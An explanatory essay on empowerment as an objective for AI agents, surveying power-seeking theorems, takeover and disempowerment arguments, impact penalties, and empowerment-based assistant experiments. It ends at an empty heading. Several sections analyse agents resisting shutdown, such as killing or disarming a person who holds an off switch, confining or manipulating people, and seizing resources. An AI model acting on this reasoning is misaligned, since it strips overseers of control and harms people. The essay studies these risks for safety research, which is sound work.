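Suppose an agent has four moves that lead to four different cells. Its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a wall makes two of the moves end in the same cell, three outcomes remain, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. Empowerment depends on what the agent could do, so the calculation uses the best mix of moves, which reaches each cell a third of the time. If the agent actually chose evenly among its four moves, it would reach the shared cell half the time, and its actions would carry only 1.5 bits. This lower number, based on the agent's actual behavior, is its effective empowerment.

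Death reduces empowerment to 0, because every action of a dead agent has the same result. Unreliable actions also reduce it. An agent that can reliably go left or right has 1 bit of empowerment. If each action has the opposite effect one time in ten, anyone who sees where the agent ended up is still slightly unsure which action it took. That uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in ten, so the agent's empowerment falls to 0.53 bits.

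Empowerment counts only the effects that an agent can sense. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the designer's choice of sensor determines which parts of the world the agent tries to control. If an agent's sensors did not register people, what happened to them would not directly affect its empowerment.

### What the agent does with this objective

An agent that maximises its own empowerment calculates how many bits of empowerment it would have in each situation it could reach, then moves towards the situation with the most. It doesn't have to use the options it gains. In *Empowerment*, a review of the early research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) compare this to owning a corkscrew, which most people would rather have than not, even if they have no plans to open a bottle.

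An agent that seeks its own empowerment tries to keep itself working, since it has no options when it is dead. It also avoids dead ends. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* calculated how many cells an agent could reach in five moves from each position in a 100-cell maze. The number ranged from 11 (3.46 bits of empowerment) to 46 (5.52 bits), and the best positions were generally those with short routes to the rest of the maze. An agent can also increase its empowerment by improving its own sensors and limbs. Outside a maze, money, energy and computers would widen its options, so a capable agent would try to acquire them.

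Empowerment can also stop motivating an agent. If the agent in the 100-cell maze looks enough steps ahead that it could get from any cell to any other, its empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere, and it has no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An AI that could do anything, including bring people back to life, might be indifferent to whether they were alive.

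### People as tools, obstacles and noise

The 2005 experiments measured how a box changes an agent's empowerment. On an open grid, the agent can reach 61 cells in five moves, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some routes and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it goes, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because it can reach about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. The agent therefore stays near a pushable box and avoids a fixed one.

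A person, like the pushable box, can be a tool or an obstacle. The box is useful only because it goes where the agent pushes it, and by the same measure a person is most useful when the agent has the most control over them.

Under this objective, being able to kill people later is a reason to keep them alive, but probably a weak one. If the agent could independently kill or spare each of eight billion people and see the results, this would add eight billion bits to its empowerment, and killing them would permanently remove those options. However, a one-gigabyte memory card also holds eight billion bits, and the agent could rewrite it repeatedly. Although people have many more possible states than alive and dead, an agent that wanted only controllable states could probably make far more of them from the same matter.

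People are also hard to predict. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents on a flat surface. One always took the turn that led to the highest empowerment, with no concern for the other agent, which approached it either in a straight line or with random turns. The empowerment-seeking agent mostly avoided the randomly turning one, because a collision would have made its own movements less predictable to it. When the other agent moved in a straight line, the two usually collided.

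Salge and colleagues suggest that a robot following a person would keep its distance for the same reason. They add that spending time with someone unpredictable might benefit the robot later, if it learned to predict them. This gives the robot a reason to study people, but confining them would also make them easier to predict.

Seeking empowerment sometimes leads agents to stay near one another. Salge and colleagues describe a simulation in which the agents could sense only how many others were nearby in each direction. Empty space looked the same everywhere, so they gathered close enough to sense differences but left room to move. They needed one another because their sensors detected nothing else. An AI that could observe the whole Earth would have plenty of things besides humans to sense and control.

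### A person who can switch the agent off

Suppose an agent can jump from any of four cells to any other in one step, so it has 2 bits of empowerment. A person with a switch turns it off at random, with a one in ten chance at each step. Once it is off, it senses the same thing whatever it did before. Its empowerment is therefore 2 bits multiplied by its chance of still being on. That gives 1.8 bits for one step ahead. For ten steps ahead, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, which gives 0.70 bits.

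The person may also be useful. Suppose they hold open the door to a fifth cell while they are alive. The agent's empowerment is then as follows.

| Situation | One step ahead (bits) | Ten steps ahead (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a switch, no fifth cell | 1.80 | 0.70 |
| No person | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Person with a switch, fifth cell open | 2.09 | 0.81 |
| Person without a switch, fifth cell open | 2.32 | 2.32 |

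If the helpful person keeps the switch, an agent that looks one step ahead would rather keep them alive, but one that looks ten steps ahead would rather kill them. Both agents would most prefer to take the switch away and keep the person, who would then be alive but unable to control the agent. If the agent could hold the door open itself, it would get 2.32 bits of empowerment without the person's help, and the person would no longer be worth keeping.

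The result depends on the person turning the agent off at random. If the person turns it off only when it enters one particular cell, the agent can still choose among four outcomes, three cells and being off, so it keeps its 2 bits of empowerment. People who enforced a few clear rules would be less of a threat to such an agent than people who might shut it down for reasons it couldn't foresee. But a rule that closed off something valuable would reduce the agent's options, and it would gain by getting around the rule.

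*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an AI that seeks power will avoid shutdown under nearly any definition of power, because an AI that cannot act has no power.

### Do other goals lead to the same behaviour?

Designers don't have to choose empowerment as the objective for an agent to seek power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that keeping options open is the best strategy for most of the goals an agent might have, under certain conditions. They define power differently from Klyubin and colleagues, as the average reward an agent could obtain across many possible goals:

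POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s, and R(s) is the part it gets for starting there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3.

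The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent must choose between shutting down, which is permanent, and carrying on, which lets it settle in any of three other states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6. In the other 18, an agent that cares about the long run should carry on. Whenever shutdown is best, swapping its reward with that of another state makes carrying on best, so goals that favour shutdown can never be in the majority.

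"Most" means that among all the reshuffled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller set. The theorem requires a finite number of states, an agent that follows the best possible policy, and a larger set of options that contains a copy of the smaller one. The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future.

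Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

The main objection to applying the theorem to trained systems is that counting possible goals doesn't tell us which goals developers will produce. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good rewards, so not every reshuffled version of a reward function is equally likely. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) thinks capable AIs with fixed goals have a reason to weaken human control, but likewise describes the theorem as a tendency across goals, not a fact about any particular agent. Clark also reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who found that randomly chosen desires produce only biases, including one towards choices that leave more choices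 open later. Gallow found no reason to think an agent would be more likely than not to act to promote its own survival.

A trained system also rarely follows the best possible policy. Turner extended the theory to learned policies in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) instead assumed that the agent learns one of the many goals that fit its training. They proved that it is likely to avoid shutting down if it then faces a new choice about whether to do so. But as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, they constructed a setting in which most of these goals would not favour shutdown, and did not otherwise limit which of them the agent might learn. The odds could be very different if training favours some goals over others or includes many examples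 of accepting shutdown.

These objections make it less certain that an AI with some other goal would seek power. They don't apply if designers make the AI's own empowerment its objective and training succeeds, because such an AI values options directly.

### Does more power for AI mean less for people?

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes power to do things from power over other people. When a researcher cures cancer and gets rich, both the researcher and the patients can do more. Power over people, by contrast, requires someone to be subject to it. Arguments that AIs will seek power are about power to do things, so Bales rejects the simple inference that people must lose whatever power AIs gain.

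Empowerment also measures power to do things, so the same gap exists for an agent that maximises it. Salge and colleagues report that when several agents each maximise their own empowerment, in some situations one can gain only if another loses, and in others they all end up with high empowerment.

Bales then considers how people could lose power anyway. An AI might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them interfering. It would have to be strong enough to control them but weak enough to benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance, a range Bales calls a "Goldilocks zone". A much stronger AI would have little reason to rule people, but it might still take the resources they need as a side effect of gaining power for other purposes.

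Even an AI in the Goldilocks zone might prefer trade to force. If it attacked people, they would fight back, perhaps with help from other AIs, but it could pay them to work instead. In the switch example, bargaining could be the agent's best option if trying to seize the switch would probably get it turned off.

Bales thinks the worst outcomes depend on whether AIs have goals that cover long periods and huge quantities of resources. An agent that maximised its empowerment over the next five moves would have a narrow goal and might need very few resources. An agent that looked centuries ahead would keep gaining from more resources, although each doubling of the number of states it could reach would add only one bit of empowerment. Designers could limit the danger by keeping the horizon short, but this would make the agent less useful for anything that takes planning.

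Bales also imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would be alive and free to run their own lives but would have no say in most of what happened. This could happen even if the AIs were purely selfish, provided people had weapons that made taking the Earth too risky. Bales regards the claims needed for radical disempowerment as speculative and considers the question unsettled.

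### Penalties for closing off options

The best argument that an empowerment-seeking agent would keep humans is that killing everyone would be irreversible. Turner and colleagues suggest that an optimal agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Human extinction would also close off options, but people, unlike a vase, can turn the agent off, so killing them might open up more options than it closed.

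Designers can make the loss count separately by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the world after the agent acts with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing. In simplified form:

penalty = average over all states of max(0, reachability without the action − reachability after it)

Reachability is close to 1 for states that are quick to reach and 0 for states that can no longer be reached. Extinction would make every state with living people unreachable, so the agent would receive a large penalty for it whether or not it cared about people.

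But the penalty is large only if the description of the world gives people enough weight. Suppose the description records only whether humans are alive and whether a vase is intact, which gives four possible states. Killing everyone and smashing the vase each make two of those states unreachable, so the penalties are equal unless the designers give more weight to states with people in them.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and other colleagues published in 2020, instead gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, in addition to its main task, and penalises changes in how well it could achieve them:

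penalty = average over the auxiliary goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

Q is the total reward the agent could expect for an auxiliary goal after acting or after doing nothing. The vertical bars mean that the method penalises gains as well as losses, including gains in the agent's power. This makes it almost the opposite of rewarding the agent for its own empowerment. It could deter an AI from seizing the switch, because doing so would make the AI better at nearly everything. It would penalise human extinction only to the extent that killing everyone changed what the AI could achieve.

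Neither penalty measures what people can do. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that relative reachability depends on which states are accessible, and attainable utility preservation on the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals. If an AI killed everyone but kept frozen embryos from which it could raise new people, a world with living humans would still be reachable, and relative reachability would penalize the AI only for the delay. That penalty would therefore protect the possibility of humans existing more reliably than it would protect the people alive today.

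A reachability penalty would protect a person's freedom even less. If an AI locks a person in a room and keeps the key, the state in which the person is outside remains reachable, because the AI can open the door. The penalty would therefore be small or zero, even though the person can no longer affect whether they get out. An objective based on human empowerment would count the locked door as a loss, because it measures what the person can bring about.

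## The case for making human empowerment the objective

Suppose a woman can go from her house to any of eight places, and each of her choices reliably takes her to a different one. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If an AI locks her in, she can be in only one place, so her empowerment falls to 0 bits, as it also does if the AI kills her. An AI that acts to increase her empowerment therefore has a reason to keep her alive and let her out, and it doesn't need to know which of the eight places she likes.

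The same reasoning applies to dangers the AI didn't create. If a broken leg would leave her with only two places to go, she would lose 2 bits of empowerment, so the AI gains by catching her before she falls. Blindness or bankruptcy would also reduce her choices.

This objective appeals largely because the AI doesn't have to work out what she wants. An AI that infers people's wants from their behaviour can get them wrong and then competently pursue the wrong thing. One that keeps all eight places open to her doesn't have to guess, and she can change her mind. The counting argument by Turner and colleagues, which gives reason to worry about power-seeking AIs, is here a reason to empower people. Even if the AI has no idea what she wants, keeping more situations open to her makes it more likely that her favourite is among them. The odds are better still if the alternative is death, because few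 people prefer death to every other outcome.

Deception is a harder case because empowerment depends on what her actions could do, whatever she believes about them. If the AI falsely tells her that seven of eight doors are locked, she still has 3 bits of empowerment, because the doors would open if she tried them. Her effective empowerment falls to 0, since she always uses the same door. But if the AI swaps the signs on the doors, even her effective empowerment can stay at 3 bits, because her choices still determine where she ends up, although she never gets where she meant to go. A measure like Heitzig and Potham's, which counts the goals a person can attain, would fall in both cases if it were calculated using her actual beliefs. An AI that maximises human empowerment has a reliable reason to be honest only if empowerment is defined this way.

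### A replacement for Asimov's laws

The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories follow three laws. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the first two. Quanta Magazine (2017) notes that the laws are full of hidden conflicts and loopholes, which was Asimov's point.

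In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed replacing the laws with three quantities for a robot to keep high. Each measures how much information an agent's actions can carry to its own or another agent's sensors.

| Asimov's law | Quantity | Whose actions | Whose sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect humans | The human's empowerment | The human's | The human's |
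| Obey humans | The human's influence through the robot | The human's | The robot's |
| Protect yourself | The robot's own empowerment | The robot's | The robot's |

The first quantity, human empowerment, reproduces the ban on harm, including harm through inaction. A person who drowns has 0 bits of empowerment whether the robot pushed them in or stood by. The quantity also limits how far protection can go. Salge does not want robots to protect people oppressively to remove every chance of harm, and shutting someone in a padded room would take away nearly all of their empowerment.

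But maximizing the same quantity can make a robot reckless with someone's life. A bedridden patient who can do eight different things has 3 bits of empowerment. If she survived an operation, she could do 64, which is 6 bits. Her expected empowerment after the operation is 6 bits multiplied by her chance of surviving, so a robot surgeon following this quantity alone would operate whenever the risk of death was below one half. Many patients, though not all, would refuse a 40% risk of death for that improvement.

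The second quantity measures how much the patient's actions affect what the robot does. If she has four commands and each makes the robot do something different, she has 2 bits of influence over it. If it ignores her, she has none. Salge and Polani regard it as an important advantage that the robot doesn't need to understand language. It only has to let her actions make a difference to what it does. However, a robot that turned left when she said "right" and right when she said "left" would score just as well as an obedient one. She could learn to use it, but the quantity rewards the robot for responding to her, whether or not it does what she means.

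The direction of influence also matters. If a designer measured how much the robot's actions could affect what the human senses, the robot would gain by manipulating her.

The third quantity gives the robot a reason to recharge its battery and stay out of holes. It also brings back the conflict over the off switch. Asimov handled such conflicts by ranking his laws. Adding the three quantities together would protect the human less than a ranking would. If the human's empowerment counted ten times as much as the robot's, the robot would reduce the human's empowerment by 1 bit to increase its own by 11 bits, which it could do by multiplying its options by about 2,000.

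A strict ranking prevents that trade but creates other problems. If the human's empowerment came first, for example, the robot surgeon would operate even after the patient refused. Another option is to leave out the third quantity, the robot's own empowerment. A broken robot can't protect or respond to anyone, so the first two quantities already give it some reason to look after itself, without rewarding it for power it has no use for.

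The paper's evidence is a set of proof-of-principle scenarios. They support the claim that designers can express something like Asimov's laws in terms of empowerment, but they fall far short of testing what a very capable robot would do with those laws.

### Cannell's argument that empowerment is nearly enough

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued that a safe AI only has to empower people and doesn't need a detailed model of human values.

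Someone who wants to found a school and someone who wants to sail round the world will both do better if they stay healthy, learn things, save money and have friends who will help. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals require the same means. Cannell thinks it grows stronger the further ahead people plan, because the early steps of nearly any long plan consist of acquiring such means. If he is right, an AI that increases what people are able to do helps with almost any long-term goal, including goals they haven't thought of yet.

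Cannell also makes an evolutionary argument. Evolution selects for having descendants, but he estimates that about 100 billion cycles of brain activity pass between a person's birth and their having children, too many for any brain to plan by simulating every step. People therefore evolved drives towards nearer things, such as status, knowledge and play, most of which Cannell interprets as forms of empowerment or steps towards it. He concludes that human values look complicated but mostly come from a simple source.

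The rest of Cannell's case concerns engineering. A selfish AI would predict many possible futures, find itself in each one, estimate how much power it had there and choose the actions that led to the futures where it had the most. An altruistic AI would do the same, but would find humans in those futures and estimate their power instead. Cannell thinks anyone who denies this similarity has to reject one of three claims: that long-term goals converge on empowerment, that an approximate measure of empowerment is useful to a general AI, or that such an AI will have a model of itself and others. He argues that nearly any technical flaw in the altruistic design would also be a flaw in the selfish one.

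That last step is less convincing than the others because, even if the flaws are the same, different parties suffer from them. An AI that misjudges its own power will find out when its plans fail, and has a strong reason to correct the mistake. If it misjudges how much power people have, people bear the loss, and the AI may go on believing that it has done well. The AI also has to decide what counts as a human. Cannell accepts that the result depends on how broadly the AI recognises agents, and says a broad definition might include animals or even the dead.

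Cannell concedes that, because of instrumental convergence, an AI that wanted to empower people would begin as a selfish AI would, by gathering knowledge and resources for itself. It would need them to help anyone. People would find it very hard to tell which kind they had built from what it said or did, so he suggests running AIs in simulated worlds, where the difference could appear before it was dangerous.

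Cannell limits his argument to the long run. People may make similar plans for the next thirty years while wanting different things this evening. Someone might want to dance, eat too much or be left alone, and none of these leaves them with more options later. Cannell names sex as the main human drive that empowerment does not explain. The problem is worse for a dying man, who will have almost no influence over the next ten years whatever the AI does. An AI that aims only to increase his influence over that period would have almost no reason to relieve his pain.

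Cannell allows for mixed designs, in which an AI pursues human empowerment along with some values learned from people. Such an AI would still have to learn what people want, but its mistakes would matter less than those of an AI guided by learned values alone, because the empowerment objective would give it a reason to keep people alive and able to object.

### Whether people seek empowerment

If Cannell is right about human motives, people should seek empowerment even when nobody rewards them for it. Two groups of researchers have looked for this in video games.

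Franziska Brändle and colleagues (2023) analysed 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Water and earth make mud, for example. A player who only wanted successes would pick the combinations most likely to produce something, while one seeking empowerment would prefer to make objects that could be used in many further combinations, even if the chance of success was lower. Brändle and colleagues found that players' choices depended on both the chance of success and how much an object would let them make next.

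Another version of the game had no recognisable meanings, so players couldn't use what they knew about the world to guess what an object might be good for. In that version, players no longer showed a drive for empowerment. This suggests that people seek options they can foresee, which fits the problem with deception above. An option people can't recognise doesn't guide their choices, even if the formula includes it.

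Aly Lidayan and colleagues (2025) compared adults, children and AI agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and work towards 22 achievements. They calculated entropy (here, the variety of situations a player reached), information gain and empowerment from the players' behaviour. Among human players, only entropy and empowerment consistently rose with progress in the game. For both humans and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept increasing.

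These results slightly favour empowerment over information gain as a description of what successful human players do, but they don't show that the players were aiming for empowerment. A pickaxe lets a player do more and is also needed to get further, so the game ties progress to empowerment. The study by Brändle and colleagues is better evidence about motives, because it compared explanations for individual choices.

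Players give up little in either game. Keeping their options open in *Little Alchemy 2* doesn't mean losing a marriage or an evening with friends. The experiments support the claim that empowerment is one of the things people want, which is weaker than Cannell's claim that most human values derive from it. The experiments also concern power that people gain through their own efforts. Someone who enjoys making tools might not enjoy receiving them all from an AI.

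### Musk and freedom of action

Elon Musk came close to proposing the same objective in December 2026 on *God Coded*, a Tablet magazine podcast. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says 'Good Chance' Humans Are Made in God's Image* (2026) concentrated on his remarks about religion and Tesla's humanoid robots, but the Chinese translation on 虎嗅网 includes his views on which values to give an AI. He says that people should defend freedom of action, thought and speech, as well as meritocracy, and find a way to instil these values in AI. He then recalls an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico years earlier, where someone suggested that an AI should maximise humanity's total freedom of action. Musk calls this a good idea and explains that people would be as free as possible to do what they want without infringing on others.

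Maximising human freedom of action would give an AI a more lasting reason to keep people than curiosity would. Such an AI values what people can do, and understanding them completely wouldn't reduce that. Musk's worry that humanity might become boring therefore doesn't apply.

The two goals would also lead to different behaviour during a war. In the Tablet conversation, Musk says that human alliances and wars would look to a superintelligence much as fights between groups of chimpanzees look to us. A curious AI might well just watch and take notes. An AI with the Puerto Rico objective would have a reason to stop the war, because the dead have no freedom of action and refugees have less than they had at home. The machines in Musk's favourite picture of the future are closer to the second AI. That picture comes from Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, in which superintelligent machines are friendly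 guardians who help humans to flourish.

Musk has not yet specified how an AI should measure freedom, how it should add one person's freedom to another's, or what counts as infringing on it. The definition of infringement matters a good deal, since almost anything a person does with land or money leaves somebody else with fewer options. Even so, this is a better safety proposal than the one he made in 2023, because human freedom is part of the goal instead of a hoped-for side effect.

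### How far the case reaches

Human empowerment as an objective supports the most demanding of the four outcomes, in which the population stays alive and free, at least for the people whose empowerment the AI counts. Keeping only records of people would not satisfy the objective, because a stored brain scan takes no actions and so has 0 bits of empowerment. Keeping a few survivors in a shelter would leave everyone else with 0 bits. People in a well-run zoo would have some empowerment, but less than outside it.

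If the AI's only objective is human empowerment, its best use of the Earth is whatever gives people the most influence. So this case, unlike the one from curiosity, also doesn't depend on people needing few resources or still having much to teach the AI.

The protection is weaker if the AI also has other goals, and people would lose their freedom before their lives. A person with a million options has about 20 bits of empowerment. Cutting those options to a thousand removes about 10 bits, so the AI's objective would treat losing 99.9% of one's options as only half as bad as dying. An AI with a strong enough competing goal might impose that loss on everyone on Earth while still refusing to kill anyone.

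Such an AI might also keep people alive as uploads, which is not what most people expect "alive" to mean. Unlike a stored scan, a running upload can act, and it might be able to do far more than a body could. Cannell expects an AI that truly wanted to empower people to favour uploading them, and finds it plausible that it would want fewer biological humans. He sees this as continuing a trend in rich and educated societies. People who believe that an upload is a copy, and that they die when the original is gone, would not agree that such an AI had preserved them.

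Designers would also have to choose whose empowerment counts. If the objective is the total empowerment of whatever humans exist, the AI could increase the total by replacing the present population with people who are better at using power. Designers could prevent this by having the AI count only particular people, such as everyone now alive. But Cannell points out that an AI with a narrow list might try to end reproduction, since children would compete with the people on the list for resources and add nothing to the AI's score.

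## How empowerment-based assistants work and how they performed in tests

To increase a person's empowerment, an AI has to be able to estimate it. Counting the eight places a woman can reach from her house is easy, but the number of possibilities grows very quickly when she takes several actions in a row. Crafter, the survival game that Lidayan and colleagues used, gives players 17 actions, so there are about two trillion sequences of ten actions. To calculate empowerment exactly, a program needs the probability that each sequence will produce each result, and then has to find the mix of sequences whose results are easiest to tell apart.

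The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can do this when all the probabilities fit in a table. It starts by weighting all action sequences equally, then repeatedly gives more weight to those whose results stand out from the average, until the number of bits stops rising. But *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that wants to reach high-empowerment situations needs this number for every situation it could get to. In a large world, it usually doesn't know the probabilities either. The four assistants below therefore increase something that is easier to estimate.

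### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues gave their assistant this reward:

reward = general reward + c × estimated human empowerment

The general reward covers matters that don't depend on the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much empowerment counts. In a small grid world, they estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 runs from each situation and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. This doesn't work when positions vary continuously, because almost every run ends in a different state. In those cases, they simulated a few short runs with random actions and used the variance of the end states, a measure of how spread out they are.

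The variance is quick to compute, but it doesn't distinguish spread caused by the person's choices from spread caused by chance. A fairly thrown die gets the same score as one that a person sets down on whichever face she wants. Du and colleagues assume that randomness is equally strong everywhere. If it isn't, the assistant could raise its score by moving the person somewhere more random.

In the grid test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the empowerment-based assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. Du and colleagues compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's moves. These are the results over 100 trials with the person in the centre and a block on each side.

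| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment from counting end states | 100% | 4.80 |
| Variance of end states | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was faster when it worked. In the failed cases, the assistant had put a block on top of the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues about the goal, so it never moved the block. An assistant that increases the person's empowerment would move it, because the block takes away one of the places the person could go.

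Du and colleagues then tested the variance measure on 20 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A copilot could override the player's controls. It earned reward for landing at the right site, but it couldn't see the site and had to infer its location from the player's last 20 inputs. Everyone played 50 rounds with this copilot and 50 with one that also received the empowerment bonus. They landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it.

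The bonus helped because a slow, steady lander is easier to control. With simulated players, it helped most when the player chose the wrong thruster 30% of the time, raising successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7%. It didn't help a player who kept repeating old inputs (38.4% without it, 37.3% with it). The human players said the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They also rated their control higher with it, averaging 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

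Both copilots were rewarded for landing, so the study shows that empowerment can improve an assistant already rewarded for the task, but not that empowerment is enough alone. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Hovering preserved the player's options because the lander could still go anywhere until it landed, but the copilot wouldn't let the player use those options.

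### A helper that maximises another agent's choice

Du and colleagues' assistant needs a simulator in which it can try out possible futures. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn from observation instead. Their helper maximises the choice available to another agent, the leader, now and in the future. They measured choice in three ways:

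- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps, given how the leader actually behaves.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

Entropic choice is calculated for a known sequence of helper actions, so the helper can't raise it by moving unpredictably. If nothing in the world happens at random, entropic choice equals the leader's effective empowerment. Otherwise it also counts noise, as the variance measure does.

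Immediate choice requires the least computing because it doesn't involve predicting the future. It is 2 bits for a leader who is equally likely to make any of four moves, and 0 for a leader who is certain to go left, even if all four directions are open. A helper could therefore increase immediate choice by making a decisive leader hesitate. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader usually picks good actions but always with some randomness.

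In their simplest test, a door separated the leader from an apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. The helper wasn't told that the leader wanted the apple. It learned to hold the door open only if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the choices the leader would have later.

In another test, the door was always open, but the apple was at the end of a corridor. A helper that looked only a short way ahead sometimes stood at the entrance and kept the leader out. A leader in a dead end has few places to go next, so blocking the corridor raised the leader's measured choice, even though it made the apple impossible to reach. Helpers that looked further ahead did not block the corridor.

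Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran Du and colleagues' method on both tests. The assistant opened the door when it looked three steps ahead, but not when it looked one or twelve steps ahead. It left the corridor clear when it looked one step ahead, but not three or twelve. No number of steps they tried worked in both tests, and a designer who doesn't know the person's goal can't choose the number to suit it.

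Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice for two larger games. In one, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one rewarded whenever the leader got an apple. In the other, a game of tag, three helpers protected a leader from pursuers. When the helpers were rewarded for the leader's choice, the leader was caught less often than when they moved at random or received the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest that choice worked better than the leader's own reward because choice changes at every step, whereas that reward changes mainly when the leader gets caught. In both games they computed the helper's reward directly from the leader's program, so these results don't show that a helper could have learned the measure by watching the leader.

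### Empowerment via Successor Representations

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, estimate effective empowerment without simulating possible futures. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), asks how much better one can predict the future after seeing what the person just did:

reward = log [P(later state | situation, both actions) / P(later state | situation, assistant's action only)]

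Suppose a person is about to walk to one of four rooms, all equally likely. Before she moves, the probability that she ends up in the kitchen is 1/4. If her first step makes the kitchen certain, the ratio of the new probability to the old is 4 and the reward is 2 bits. If the other three doors are locked, the kitchen was already certain before she moved, so the reward is 0. The assistant maximises the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less, so it also gains by opening doors the person will need later.

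Neural networks estimate the two probabilities by learning to tell whether a state later followed from a given situation or came from another occasion. One network receives the person's action as input and another doesn't, and the difference between their scores is the assistant's reward. The assistant learns by trial and error while acting alongside the person.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this objective and what the person wants:

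√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is the total effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward across all the goals they might have, and β measures how consistently they choose better actions over worse ones. Increasing E therefore raises the minimum possible value of J. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, and that the person can eventually reach every state. Real goals aren't spread evenly, since nearly everyone would rather be well than ill. The last assumption fails if people can die, because a dead person can't reach any other state.

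With two blocks in the block-moving grid, ESR learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but eventually did as well. With more blocks, ESR did much better than their method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then ran tests in *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program that imitated a human player in place of a person. The scores in three kitchens were as follows.

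| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful comparison, because it matched or beat both of the other methods in two kitchens and came close in the third. ESR scored 21% to 40% higher than the random assistant. In one round, the ESR assistant waited until the other cook put an onion in an empty pot, then added one to the same pot, even though another pot was nearly full. This made the other cook's choice of pot matter more, but it may not have been the fastest way to finish a dish.

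Myers and colleagues name three ways the objective could go wrong. One is that some goals close off others. For example, a family with a child has fewer options for holidays, but Myers and colleagues don't want an assistant to stop people having children for that reason.

Another is that an assistant might raise its score by restricting what it observes. They give no example, but suppose a person is locked in one of two rooms, and she always types in one and always reads in the other. An assistant that can see which room she is in learns nothing more from her action, so her effective empowerment is 0. If the assistant turns its camera off, it can tell from whether it hears typing which room she is in, and therefore where she will be later. Her action then appears to carry 1 bit of information about her future location, even though she is still locked in.

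The third danger is deliberate misuse. Changing the reward's sign from plus to minus makes the same program minimise a person's empowerment, and Myers and colleagues imagine somebody using it to handicap political opponents. Better estimates of empowerment would improve both the helpful and the harmful versions. Myers and colleagues also note that ESR needs to observe the person's actions and that they did not test it with real people.

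### Empower, a method for language models

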